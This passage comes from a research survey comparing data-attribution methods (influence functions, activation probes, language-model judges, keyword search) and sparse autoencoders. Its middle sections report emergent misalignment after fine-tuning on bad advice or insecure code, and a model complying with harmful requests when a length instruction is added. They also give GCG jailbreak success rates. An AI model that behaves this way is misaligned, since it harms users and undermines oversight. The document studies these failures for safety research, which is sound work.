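| EK-FAC | 0.59 → 1.00 | 0.06 → 1.00 | 0.19 → 0.55 |
| TrackStar | 0.14 → 0.96 | 0.03 → 0.13 | 0.07 → 0.32 |
| TRAK | 0.36 → 0.37 | 0.00 → 0.24 | 0.03 → 0.03 |
| BM25 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

After the repair, the dot product and EK-FAC match BM25 on the function task and do slightly better with distractors. On the sorting rules, the best gradient method finds only about half of the documents that BM25 finds.

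Without distractors, the log-odds loss alone raised the dot product's average recall from 0.07 to 0.99, while taking the top ten tokens under cross-entropy raised it only to 0.12. With distractors, adding up the log-odds token scores instead of averaging them raised the dot product's recall from 0.05 to 0.85 and EK-FAC's from 0.18 to 0.99. So dividing by length caused most of the remaining drop in recall. But adding up scores favors long texts, and here the long texts happen to be the correct ones.

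Much of the repaired methods' success on the function task may also come from the answer token. Under the log-odds loss, it filled the ten highest positions 5 to 11 times as often as expected from its share of the text, while no other kind of token exceeded 1.4 times. Each value belongs to only one function, so v2 appears several times in every document about f2, once in each of f2's distractors and nowhere else. Ranking documents by how often v2 occurs would therefore put all the correct ones first, but Yu and colleagues didn't include this baseline. Counting the answer would fail on the sorting task because every document names both queues, and the repaired methods also do much worse there.

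TrackStar's weak result with distractors is weak evidence of how the full method would perform, because Yu and colleagues left out the optimizer correction. They also left out the query gradients, which Chang and colleagues had mixed into the Hessian estimate to give lower ranks to texts that imitate the query's template.

Chang and colleagues also tried different output functions for TrackStar, including log-odds, and found that the gradient of the ordinary loss worked best. The findings may differ because Chang and colleagues trained their model for only two passes over its corpus, while Yu and colleagues trained theirs on each document between 4 and 200 times. If a model hasn't memorized its training texts, $1-p$ varies less between the useful and the useless tokens, so removing it should make less difference.

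### Retraining on real facts

Yu and colleagues then tested the repair on the real facts from the 2022 benchmark, FTRACE, using the 300-million-parameter version of mT5. They chose 50 facts that the model had learned in fine-tuning. FTRACE labels 11,522 training examples as stating those facts, and for each method they removed the same number of examples, taking the ones it ranked highest. They also tested removing the labeled examples themselves. They fine-tuned the model again eight times for each gradient method and three times each for BM25 and the labeled examples, and compared its accuracy with that of models fine-tuned on all the data.

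| Examples removed | Fall on the 50 facts (points) | Fall on other facts with the same relations (points) | Share of labeled examples removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 8 | 4.2 | 13% |
| TRAK, log-odds | 40 | 11.7 | 24% |
| EK-FAC | 30 | 10.9 | 17% |
| EK-FAC, log-odds and top ten | 46 | 13.9 | 28% |
| Dot product | 7 | 3.1 | 8% |
| Dot product, log-odds and top ten | 23 | 7.7 | 18% |
| BM25 | 15 | 2.4 | 76% |
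| All labeled examples | 9 | 1.1 | 100% |

BM25 keyword search found three quarters of the labeled examples, but removing its picks lowered accuracy by only 15 points, with a standard error of 5. Removing EK-FAC's picks lowered accuracy much more, with or without the repair, so they were clearly more influential. Without the repair, the other two gradient methods, TRAK and the dot product, produced smaller drops than BM25, but the differences could be due to chance.

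Nearly all of the improvement comes from the log-odds loss. EK-FAC reached 44 points with that loss over all tokens, and taking only the top ten added just two more. This supports the $1-p$ explanation with data that Yu and colleagues didn't design. It supports the dilution explanation less, perhaps because the examples are single sentences with few irrelevant tokens.

The better gradient rankings also did more damage to other facts with the same relation, such as other people's birthplaces. Yu and colleagues attribute this to some top-ranked examples that teach the general pattern of answers for a relation. The examples BM25 picked had a smaller effect but were more specific to the 50 facts. This difference might matter to someone who wants to remove one fact from a model without disturbing similar ones.

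TRAK's rise from 8 to 40 starts from a weaker version than the one Park and colleagues tested, which combined scores from ten models. Some of the effect in that earlier test may also have been chance. In Yu and colleagues' control, models retrained on all the data got only 86% of the chosen facts right, a fall of 14 points with nothing removed. If Park and colleagues' models varied as much, chance alone could explain the falls they found for BM25 (10%) and the labeled examples (12%), but about 20 points of TRAK's 34% fall would still be a real effect.

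### Unique names and other limits

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that BM25's success shows a need for datasets "where surface-level text overlap is not a reliable shortcut". Their distractors copy the question's form, but none mentions the function in the question. A distractor such as "f2 and f7 are easy to confuse" would be a much harder test for keyword search, as are DataDignity's altered articles, which keep the right names but change the facts. The sorting task has the same weakness because each type of object has its own property words. "Red strap" occurs only in documents about luggage, so BM25 can find those documents without matching "valise".

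They also list limits on the gradient side. Every answer is a single token, each model learns only one kind of task, and someone with a real question has no labeled documents to help choose how many top tokens to average. Fine-tuning also damaged the models. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, accuracy fell from 49.5% to 33.9% after the sorting task, to 31.5% after the function task and to 19.7% with distractors. Models that have memorized their training data so heavily may exaggerate the effect of the $1-p$ factor compared with a model that has seen most of its training data once or twice.

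Keyword search methods such as BM25 have fewer names to match when the target is a grammatical pattern. *Under the Influence* trained small models with and without sentences containing a particular pattern, then tested whether each method could find those sentences. To isolate the pattern, it ranked sentences by how much more they influenced a correct sentence than an incorrect version of it. For quantifiers after "there are", as in "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten sentences contained the pattern when ranked by K-FAC, a simpler relative of EK-FAC. BM25 did worse on these and on words such as "anymore" that need a negation, and about as well on questions such as "Which girls ran?". But BM25 found sentences with "himself" or "herself" perfectly, while the best gradient method reached only 30%. In that case, the correct and incorrect sentences differ in a single word, which is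 itself the pattern.

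## Tracing harmful behavior to post-training data

In the fact-tracing benchmarks, keyword search usually had names to match. Post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, mostly teaches behavior, such as what to refuse and what tone to take, and a behavior may have no names to search for. The extreme case is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave in unrelated conversations. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when a model they had fine-tuned on insecure code began to advocate enslaving humans. Fine-tuning on subtly harmful medical or legal advice has the same effect.

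### Why keyword search should fail here

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on bad career advice and asked it questions such as "If you were ruler of the world, what would you do?" One of the training examples with the highest influence scores tells a digital strategist to avoid courses and post on social media at random. This example shares only "if", "of", "the" and "you" with the question, and BM25 gives such common words almost no weight. Topic words don't help either, because every training example is about careers.

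Searching for harmful themes may also fail, because a document can match a harmful behavior in subject but have little influence on it. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found sparse autoencoder features that made models misaligned when strengthened, then ranked a million web documents by how strongly they activated these features. The top documents included many stories about villains and domination, but fine-tuning on them didn't reliably cause emergent misalignment unless a language model first turned their content into instruction-response pairs.

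*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that the closer a prompt was to the fine-tuning data in the original model's activations, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be. The study used 822 ordinary chat prompts, and the rank correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73. That correlation is between averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, at the best layer for each model, so it would be weaker for single prompts. Part of the closeness comes from format. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average, even though the content stayed the same. A separate embedding model might also detect some of this similarity.

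However, the failure of keyword search here is an untested prediction, since none of the studies below ran BM25 or an outside embedding model. Their text-only baselines are classifiers and language models that judge whether an example is harmful, which doesn't require any shared words.

### Concept Influence: from an influence function to a dot product

An ordinary influence function needs a specific output to explain. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, argue that this draws it toward texts that resemble one answer on the surface, when the researcher wants to explain a general trait. They replace the loss on the answer with the strength of a concept in the model's activations. The concept is a direction $v$ at one layer, such as the average difference between the model's activations when a system prompt tells it to be evil and when one tells it to be kind. With $a(x,\theta)$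 for the activations on a test text $x$, and the same minus sign as in the first section, the influence of training example $z$ is

$$\mathcal{I}_v(z)=-\,\nabla_\theta f_v(x,\theta)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta),\qquad f_v(x,\theta)=v^{\top}a(x,\theta)$$

This takes as much computation as before, but Kowal and colleagues reduce it to a dot product in five steps:

1. They leave out the inverse Hessian.
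2. They split each gradient at the chosen layer, using the chain rule. If $J_x$ is the table of how much each activation on $x$ changes with each parameter, the score becomes $-v^{\top}J_xJ_z^{\top}\nabla_a L(z)$.
3. They replace $J_xJ_z^{\top}$ with the identity matrix, which leaves $-v^{\top}\nabla_a L(z)$. The test text appeared only in $J_x$, so it no longer affects the score.
4. The remaining gradient describes how the activations would have to move to make the training response more likely. They replace it with the difference between the activations on the training response $y$ and on the model's own response $y'$ to the same prompt $p$. The score is now $v^{\top}[a(p,y)-a(p,y')]$, which they call the projection difference.
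5. They leave out the model's own response. The result, $v^{\top}a(p,y)$, is the vector filter.

Steps 3 and 4 are substitutions with no bound on the error, so only retraining can show whether the short formula still measures influence. The last step can also misrank examples. Suppose one training response scores 3 along the concept direction and the model's own response scores 2.8, while another training response scores 1.5 and the model's own response scores 0. The vector filter ranks the first example higher, although the model has almost nothing to learn from it. The projection difference is 0.2 for the first example and 1.5 for the second, so it ranks the second higher.

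The vector filter took 57 seconds on 1,000 examples, compared with 142 for the projection difference, 1,161 for influence functions and 1,170 for Concept Influence. The last two figures exclude the time needed to compute the inverse Hessian. Like representation similarity, the vector filter takes little compute but doesn't work from text alone.

For the retraining test, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets of political opinions, medical advice, code and math solutions, each half harmless and half bad. They then removed the examples each method ranked highest, retrained the model, and had a language model rate how evil the answers were. Concept Influence did best on all four datasets. The vector filter and the projection difference beat ordinary influence functions on opinions and medical advice, which are close to the test questions. On math mistakes, the vector filter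 sometimes failed completely. The order of the methods also depends on the trait and the model. For sycophancy rather than evil, the projection difference did best on two datasets. On Llama 3.1 8B, all the vector methods beat influence functions.

Another experiment used OASST1, a set of real conversations with human-written responses. Fine-tuning on all of it raised a base model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Fine-tuning on only the 5% that the vector filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8. Some of that reduction may come from using less data, since the evil score rose with the amount of training.

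Kowal and colleagues cite BM25's win on the 2022 benchmark as a reason for their method, but the four methods they compare all use the model's internals. Simple text baselines might have done well on their datasets. In both harmless examples they print from the opinions dataset, the assistant explains that, as an AI, it doesn't have personal opinions, while in the bad examples it asserts conspiracies. If these examples are typical, a bag-of-words classifier could separate the two halves of the dataset. For the math solutions, a language model could check the arithmetic.

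### Ranking examples that are all harmful

Paulo and colleagues included text-only baselines. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, which made 45% of its answers to 44 general questions misaligned. To get influence scores, they sampled ten answers to each question and weighted each answer's gradient by how much better or worse the answer was than the other nine. They compared these scores with WildGuard, the safety classifier from DATE-LM's toxicity test. WildGuard labels all the training examples as harmful, so they ranked the examples by the probability it gave to that label. Each result is an average over 12 training runs.

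| Method | Misaligned answers after removing its top 20% | After removing its bottom 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Influence scores | about 40% | almost 55% |
| WildGuard | no significant change from 45% | about 47% |

Removing a random 20% hardly changed the rate. The gap between removing the top examples and removing the bottom ones was about 15 points for influence scores and about two for WildGuard. Influence scores also produced larger gaps on bad automotive and educational advice. A simple gradient cosine did nearly as well as EK-FAC.

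WildGuard did better in another test, where Paulo and colleagues sorted the examples into ten groups by score and trained a separate model on each group. More harmful groups produced more misaligned models, though the trend was mostly weaker than with influence scores. The team also had a language model rate each example on wrongness, potential harm, the user's vulnerability, subtlety and overconfidence. Wrongness and overconfidence correlated moderately with influence, but selecting data by these ratings changed misalignment less than selecting by EK-FAC.

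When half of the training data was good advice, WildGuard ranked a random bad example above a random good one 99.98% of the time, compared with 91.7% for EK-FAC (this measure is the AUC, and chance is 50%). But removing EK-FAC's top 20% left a slightly less misaligned model than removing WildGuard's. DATE-LM's toxicity test also showed this mismatch between how well a method detects bad examples and how much removing its top picks helps. Removing 20% of the data leaves most of the bad examples in place, so the result depends on which ones remain as well as on how many.

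Paulo and colleagues suspect that better text baselines exist, and the examples they print suggest one. Six answers from ten of the most influential examples contain "only", "solely" or "exclusively", as in "Focus solely on mastering HTML and CSS", while none of the ten least influential answers do. The least influential answers are often just unhelpful, such as one recommending a beginners' course to an engineer with 14 years of experience. Twenty examples are weak evidence, but a classifier that counts words, trained on some of the influence scores, might reproduce much of the ranking.

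Such a classifier would need influence scores from the right model. For career advice, rankings from different models were sometimes negatively correlated, while rankings from two training runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Removing examples from OLMo's data was generally less effective with other models' scores than with OLMo's own. A text-only method can't capture these differences between models.

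Low-influence examples also taught the narrow task less well. Models trained on the bottom 20% gave bad career advice just under 80% of the time, down from about 95%. The scores therefore partly measure how well an example teaches bad career advice.

### Harmful data that looks benign

Fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data can also weaken a model's refusals, even though no single example looks harmful. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) argue that content filters will miss such data and that gradients can find it. They simplified LoRIF by leaving out its Hessian correction and computing gradients only through the model's last four blocks of layers. This let them process all 939,343 examples of Tulu 3, a popular post-training dataset, in about an hour on eight H100 GPUs.

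They first tested the method on emergent misalignment, using 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 similar examples of secure code. They scored each example by how closely its gradient matched the gradients of the fine-tuned model's harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. The AUC for separating insecure from secure code was 0.865 for a Mistral model but only 0.604 for a Qwen model, where chance is 0.5. Before fine-tuning, the AUCs were 0.431 and 0.552. The link between the code and the harmful answers therefore appears mainly after fine-tuning, which limits the method's use as a filter before training. When the Qwen model scored the code against the Mistral model's harmful answers, the AUC fell to 0.247, so secure code usually scored higher.

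For Tulu 3, the reference texts were 43,469 unsafe responses from a public safety dataset. Reddy and colleagues computed gradients with a small Qwen model, removed the 20% of Tulu 3 that best matched the reference texts, and trained four other models on the rest. Their text-only baseline used Qwen 3 8B to rate every example's safety from 0 to 5. They also tried an earlier gradient method by He and colleagues. The table shows how often the models gave harmful answers under GCG, a jailbreak attack that adds an optimized string of characters to a harmful request. Each figure is the average of three training runs.

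| Removed from Tulu 3 | Qwen 3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Olmo 2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.7% | 38.0% | 48.3% | 11.7% |
| Random 20% | 52.0% | 40.0% | 48.0% | 9.7% |
| Language model judge | 47.3% | 39.0% | 46.3% | 8.7% |
| He and colleagues' gradients | 46.3% | 35.3% | 49.0% | 9.3% |
| Reddy and colleagues' gradients | 37.0% | 30.3% | 41.3% | 7.0% |

The new gradient method does best on all four models, but the comparison may have been unfair to the judge. The judge has only six possible scores, so many examples tie, and Reddy and colleagues broke ties at random. The judge's filter removed between 15.4% and 15.7% of each of seven subsets, covering math, code, tables and science. The rates would be this uniform if nearly all of these examples scored 0 and the cutoff fell among the zeros. If so, only about 5% of Tulu 3 scored above 0, and about three quarters of the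 examples the filter removed were chosen at random.

Results for smaller removals on Llama 3.2 1B fit this explanation:

| Share removed | Judge | Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36.3% | 35.0% |
| 10% | 35.0% | 33.7% |
| 20% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
| 40% | 43.0% | 39.0% |

At 5% and 10%, the differences are smaller than the standard errors. Reddy and colleagues conclude that gradients find a larger pool of harmful data than a judge can. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that the judge ran out of distinct scores. A judge with a finer scale might have matched the gradients for longer.

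Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, used a text classifier without this problem. They ranked two harmless-looking instruction datasets, Alpaca and Dolly, by the probability that Llama Guard gave to "unsafe". Their own method scores each example much like the projection difference, along a direction that separates complying with a harmful request from refusing it. They then fine-tuned models on each method's riskiest or safest 1,000 examples and measured how often the models complied with harmful requests. These are the results for Llama 3 8B, Dolly and one set of requests:

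| Selection method | Riskiest 1,000 | Safest 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 37.0% | 37.0% |
| Llama Guard | 82.5% | 66.8% |
| He and colleagues' gradients | 79.3% | 55.5% |
| GradSafe (gradients) | 77.5% | 65.0% |
| DataShield (activations) | 91.0% | 2.0% |

Llama Guard, a text classifier, picked riskier examples than He and colleagues' method in 10 of the 18 combinations of model, dataset and test, and riskier examples than GradSafe in 14. So it was at least as good as these two gradient methods at finding the worst data. DataShield beat Llama Guard in 17 combinations. Llama Guard also judged the answers, though, which may have favored the examples it had rated unsafe.

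On Dolly, the examples the classifier ranked safest did more damage than random ones, and the two gradient methods had the same problem. A classifier of harmful text has little basis for ranking one harmless recipe above another. DataShield's direction measures compliance, which can vary even among harmless examples.

### Tracing a behavior that nobody planted

In the emergent misalignment experiments, researchers chose the harmful data themselves. Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri found an unplanned case, which they describe in *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), published by the interpretability company Goodfire. OLMo 2 7B learned to comply with some harmful requests if they included a formatting instruction. It refuses to write a message spreading false information about a competitor, but usually complies if the request adds "(no more than 50 words)". The behavior appeared during direct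 preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer the accepted response in each pair over the rejected one.

They ran pairs of responses through the model as it was before DPO and compared the average activations. For each of 150 harmful requests, they subtracted the activations for the pre-DPO model's refusal from those for the post-DPO model's harmful answer, then averaged the differences into one vector. For each training example, they subtracted the activations for the rejected response from those for the accepted one, and they ranked the examples by the cosine similarity between this difference and the vector. In the top-ranked examples, the accepted response complied with an offensive request and the rejected response refused.

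They compared the vector method with LESS and with GPT-5-mini, which rated how much more toxic each accepted response was than the rejected one. Removing the 30,000 examples that the vector method ranked highest, out of 378,000, and retraining reduced the harmful behavior by 63%, more than either alternative. But both alternatives did better at the smallest removal size tested. Swapping the accepted and rejected labels on the same 30,000 examples reduced the behavior by 78%, with a small loss in math ability.

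Ranking the whole dataset cost about $30 with the vector, $320 with LESS and $500 with the judge, so the text-only method was the most expensive. But the $30 excludes building the vector. To find the 150 requests, the researchers ran 8,000 prompts with and without the formatting instruction on both versions of the model, generating 100 responses for each combination. GPT-5-mini rated all 3.2 million responses. The judge's ranking needed about 756,000 ratings, so at the same price per rating, building the vector would have cost about $2,100. Researchers who already had examples of the behavior could skip most of this work.

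Goodfire's page mentions outside embedding models as an alternative but reports no test of one. It doesn't report a lexical baseline either, though one would be easy to build for this dataset because refusals use stock phrases. A search for examples with "I'm sorry, but I can't" in the rejected response and not in the accepted one would find many pairs of the kind that ranked highest, however the request was worded and with very little computation. It is unknown whether removing those pairs would work as well as removing the ones the vector picked.

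### When every method ties with random removal

In a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, Rosser and Lee applied similar methods to ordinary assistant behaviors. They fine-tuned an early version of OLMo 3 7B that had not been post-trained on 25,000 examples, and chose seven behaviors that this made more common, including bold formatting, presenting both sides, liberal-leaning answers, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. They ranked the training data for each behavior with four methods: a language model judge (Gemini 3 Flash), a probe, a comparison of activation changes, and EK-FAC. They then removed the top 10% or 25% of the examples and retrained the model.

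For every behavior except refusal, the methods generally did no better than removing random examples. The probe appeared to succeed on citing ethical frameworks, but that result came from a model that had hardly learned to act as an assistant.

The methods did work on a control experiment, where Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless chats. Each method removed 6,000 examples:

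| Method | Risky examples found | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | – | 18.72% |
| Random | 50.3% | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.15% |
| Activation changes | 67.6% | 6.14% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.65% |
| Language model judge | 97.3% | 0.00% |

The judge performs clearly best, and EK-FAC barely beats random removal, the reverse of Paulo and colleagues' result. Here a method only had to tell bad examples from good ones, because a perfect method could remove every bad example. In Paulo and colleagues' main test, all the examples were bad and most of them stayed in the data, so a method had to find the ones that mattered most. The control is also easy for text-only methods, because all the bad examples are about money. A search for words like "invest" and "loan" might have done nearly as well as the judge.

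A tie on the other behaviors could mean that all four methods rank examples badly, or that no small set of examples was responsible. Rosser and Lee's evidence mostly favors the second explanation. Training on nothing but coding problems also produced all the behaviors except refusal, though bold formatting and validating feelings were weaker. Only about 0.2% of the examples combined "valid" with words such as "feelings" or "concern", but removing 10% of the data didn't make the model say "your feelings are valid" any less. A lexical filter that caught every direct example of bold text, by deleting all double asterisks from the training data, left the share of answers with bold text unchanged.

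The researchers suspect that the early model had already learned these behaviors as part of an assistant character, and that any chat-like training brings out that character. One stage of the model's earlier training included instruction-following examples. When they started from a version without that stage, filtering worked somewhat better, especially for validating feelings.

Poor ranking may still have contributed. The prompt instructed the judge to ignore an example's topic and look for general signs such as compliance and deference, whichever behavior was under study. A judge following these instructions could easily miss an example that validates a user's feelings. The successful control doesn't rule out poor ranking, because recognizing reckless financial advice is much easier than finding whatever makes a model use bold text.

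In either case, the tie doesn't show that the judge is as good as EK-FAC at finding influential data. If removing any 10% of the examples has the same effect, even a perfect method would tie with random removal. A retraining test can compare methods only if some removal of that size is known to work better than random removal. The control meets this condition, since removing all 6,000 risky examples by their labels brought misalignment to zero, but nobody has found such a removal for most of the seven behaviors.

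Refusal is the exception. Training on coding problems alone didn't produce it, and adding back the quarter of the data that the judge or the probe ranked highest restored it. The judge and the probe worked best on this behavior, and the probe needed far less compute. The judge needed the most compute of the four methods, more than even EK-FAC, which takes about two hours on eight H200 graphics cards. EK-FAC spends most of that time approximating the Hessian and can reuse the approximation for every behavior, while the judge has to process the whole dataset again for each one.

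## Sparse autoencoders against bag-of-words, linear and random baselines

The methods so far trace a behavior to training data. Sparse autoencoders are used to explain it through labeled features inside the network. If a feature labeled "Polish cities" helps explain why a model wrote "Warsaw", it should at least be active on texts that mention Polish cities, and strengthening it should make the model write about them. Researchers have compared autoencoders with simpler methods on both tests. Many of the simpler methods take little compute but still use the model's activations as well as text.

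### Counting words detects concepts about as well as the best autoencoder feature

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) ran both tests on two of Google's open models, the two- and nine-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, at two layers each. They took 500 concepts per layer from the labels on a public set of autoencoders for these models, so every concept has a feature that should represent it.

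In the detection task, a method scores texts by how strongly the concept is present. Methods that need training get 144 labeled texts per concept. GPT-4o-mini wrote the half that contain the concept, for less than a cent per concept, and the other half are ordinary answers from the Gemma model under study. The evaluation texts also include harder negatives that use a related word in a different sense, such as a text about a savings bank when the concept is river banks. The table gives the AUC, where chance is 0.5.

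| Method | Works from | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | activations | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | activations | 0.940 |
| Language model judge | text | 0.929 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen with the labeled texts | activations | 0.917 |
| Bag of words | text | 0.914 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its label | activations | 0.695 |
| Integrated gradients | gradients | 0.426 |
| Input × gradient | gradients | 0.246 |

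Difference in means takes the average activations on texts with the concept, subtracts the average on texts without it, and uses the result as a direction. The bag-of-words method fits a logistic regression to word counts. The two gradient methods, which are unrelated to training data attribution, train a classifier on the activations and use its gradients to score each token. Both score below 0.5, which means that more often than not they rank a text without the concept above one with it. Reversing the ranking from input × gradient would give 0.754, so its scores contain information about the concept, and the problem may be how the token scores are combined into a score for the whole text.

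The gap between 0.695 and 0.914 exaggerates the autoencoder's weakness, because the bag-of-words classifier learned from labeled texts. When Wu and colleagues used the same texts to pick the best feature from the whole autoencoder, the score rose to 0.917, because the autoencoder usually contained a good feature under a different label.

The bag-of-words score is probably inflated too. Wu and colleagues note that the classifier exploits statistical biases in text written by language models. In the training texts, GPT-4o-mini wrote the positives and Gemma wrote the negatives, so a classifier can do well by learning which words GPT-4o-mini prefers. All the positives for a concept also respond to one genre of instruction (prose, code or math), while the negatives come from all three. Probes and difference in means can use these shortcuts as well, but a sparse autoencoder feature chosen by its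 label can't. The harder negatives, which GPT-4o-mini also wrote, limit how much the shortcuts help.

The concepts are easy to detect by counting words. Wu and colleagues say the labels are often about particular tokens and miss more abstract ideas. On such concepts, the best activation method beat word counts by only 0.03. A benchmark of concepts that word counts don't reveal, such as whether the writer is being sarcastic, would better test what activations add.

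### Prompting is the best way to steer

Researchers steer a model with a feature by adding the feature's direction to the model's activations while it writes. Wu and colleagues had each steered model answer ten ordinary instructions per concept. A language model judge gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for containing the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer that scores 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5, and one that scores 2, 2 and 0 gets 0. They tried 14 steering strengths, chose the best on five instructions and measured the score on the other five. For the prompting baseline, a language model wrote an instruction asking for the concept, which they put before the user's instruction.

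| Method | Steering score (0–2) |
|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.894 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added weights) | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its label | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen with the labeled texts | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 |

ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' own method, learns one direction for both detecting and steering. The linear probe was nearly the best detector but the worst of the listed methods at steering. Choosing a feature that detected the concept better didn't improve steering either. Activations can carry information about a concept along a direction that has little effect on what the model writes.

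Steering is one of the main proposed uses of sparse autoencoders, and in this comparison it works much less well than prompting. An autoencoder that steers poorly could still give a correct account of the model. Prompting can control a model's behavior but doesn't explain it, because asking a model to mention bridges doesn't reveal why it mentioned one unasked.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that this test didn't fully show what autoencoders can do. They found that autoencoder features come close to LoRA on AxBench when a supervised procedure selects and labels them. That would be a large improvement on the score of 0.165, but LoRA scored well below prompting, and the procedure needs labeled data, which removes one advantage of an unsupervised method.

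Prompting doesn't always score highest. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, October 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes a benchmark on making Llama-3.1-8B answer in a chosen language. Difference in means scored 84.5 out of 100 on the raw activations and 42.3 on autoencoder features, while an English prompt scored 67.7. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that autoencoders were available for only five of the model's layers, which may explain some of the gap between the two difference-in-means scores.

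### Probing with scarce and messy data

A sparse autoencoder might help most when labels are few or unreliable, because a probe has less to learn if each feature already stands for a concept. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on 113 yes-or-no datasets, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. The tests used Gemma 2 9B, and the main ones were repeated on Llama 3.1 8B.

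The autoencoder probe is a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 features whose average activity differs most between the two classes. The baselines are five standard classifiers trained on the raw activations: logistic regression, logistic regression after principal component analysis, nearest neighbors, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. None of the baselines uses only the text, so the experiment tests whether the autoencoder adds anything to the activations but doesn't show how much of each dataset a classifier based on word counts could solve.

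They made the task harder in four ways:

- They trained on as few as two examples.
- They made one class as rare as 5% of the data.
- They flipped up to half of the training labels.
- They changed the test texts, for example by translating them or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters.

Comparing the best of many autoencoder probes with one baseline would favor autoencoders, because the best of many attempts is partly lucky. For ordinary, scarce and unbalanced data, Kantamneni and colleagues instead chose the method with the best validation score for each dataset, once with autoencoder probes among the options and once without, and compared the results on test data. With ordinary data, they chose an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and including these probes slightly lowered average test performance. With scarce or unbalanced data, including them made no meaningful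 difference. Validation scores are misleading when labels are flipped or texts are changed, so for those conditions they compared one autoencoder probe directly with logistic regression, and it again gave no advantage.

An autoencoder feature with a plausible label may behave much like a keyword search, as one labeled "mentions of living rooms" did. It recognized texts containing the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 on French translations. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the phrase into 15 languages, the feature was most active on the English version and completely inactive on the French one.

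Kantamneni and colleagues also tried to explain why Bricken and colleagues had reported a slight advantage for autoencoder probes in 2024. That study used one dataset and took each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, while Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. When they switched the autoencoder probes to the highest value, the share of datasets on which the probes beat the last-token baselines rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the baselines still used only one token. When they added a baseline that learns which tokens to give weight to, the share fell to 8.7%.

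The percentages would fit one, nine and four wins out of 46 datasets, although the paper reports 60 datasets. Either way, the apparent advantage and its disappearance both depend on a few datasets. The finding that autoencoders showed no average benefit in any condition is more solid.

### How an automated interpretability score works

Autoencoders have far too many features for people to check, so researchers usually have language models label and grade them. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, describe a typical procedure:

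1. Collect up to 15 texts on which the feature is most active.
2. Ask a language model for a short description of what they have in common.
3. Gather 100 other texts, 50 that activate the feature and 50 random ones that don't.
4. Give a second language model the description and ask it which of the 100 texts activate the feature.

The score is the fraction of the 100 texts that the second model classifies correctly. If it correctly labels 45 of the 50 texts that activate the feature and 48 of the 50 that don't, the score is 0.93.

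Random guessing scores 0.5 on this mix of texts. A feature active only on the word "bridge" will score close to 1, because its description is "the word 'bridge'" and the second model only has to look for that word. A feature that responds to sarcasm will probably score lower even with a perfect description, because the model will misjudge some of the texts. The score therefore favors features that detect particular words, as a keyword search does.

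Random negatives also make it hard to detect descriptions that are too broad. "Mentions of living rooms" would score almost perfectly for the feature above, since 50 random English texts are very unlikely to include one about a *salon*. The test would need texts that mention living rooms in other words or other languages to show whether the feature responds to the phrase or the concept. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend difficult negatives of this kind, and cite work showing that one description may fit many unrelated features.

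They also cite an experiment in which automated scores were similar for trained language models and for models with random weights. Even in an untrained network, activations depend on the input token, so a feature could be active on one word and be described well without reflecting anything the model has learned.

A high interpretability score is also a weak sign that an autoencoder will be good for steering the model. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 autoencoders on three language models and compared their interpretability scores with their steering scores. The rank correlation (Kendall's) was 0.298, which means that the two scores put a pair of autoencoders in the same order about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers then selected the features that most changed the model's next-token probabilities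 when strengthened. These features steered 52.5% better on average than those chosen by the best earlier method, but among them the correlation between interpretability and steering disappeared.

### Partly random autoencoders score almost as well

An autoencoder has two parts. The encoder determines how active each feature is on a given input, and the decoder gives each feature a direction, which it multiplies by the feature's activity to rebuild the original activations. Korznikov and colleagues reasoned that if the usual scores measure how well an autoencoder has learned these parts, they should fall sharply when one part is random. They trained three restricted versions:

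- A frozen decoder keeps random directions throughout training, so only the encoder learns.
- A soft-frozen decoder also starts with random directions, and each can move only as long as its cosine with the starting direction stays at 0.8 or more.
- A frozen encoder keeps random weights, so training can change only the threshold at which features become active and the decoder.

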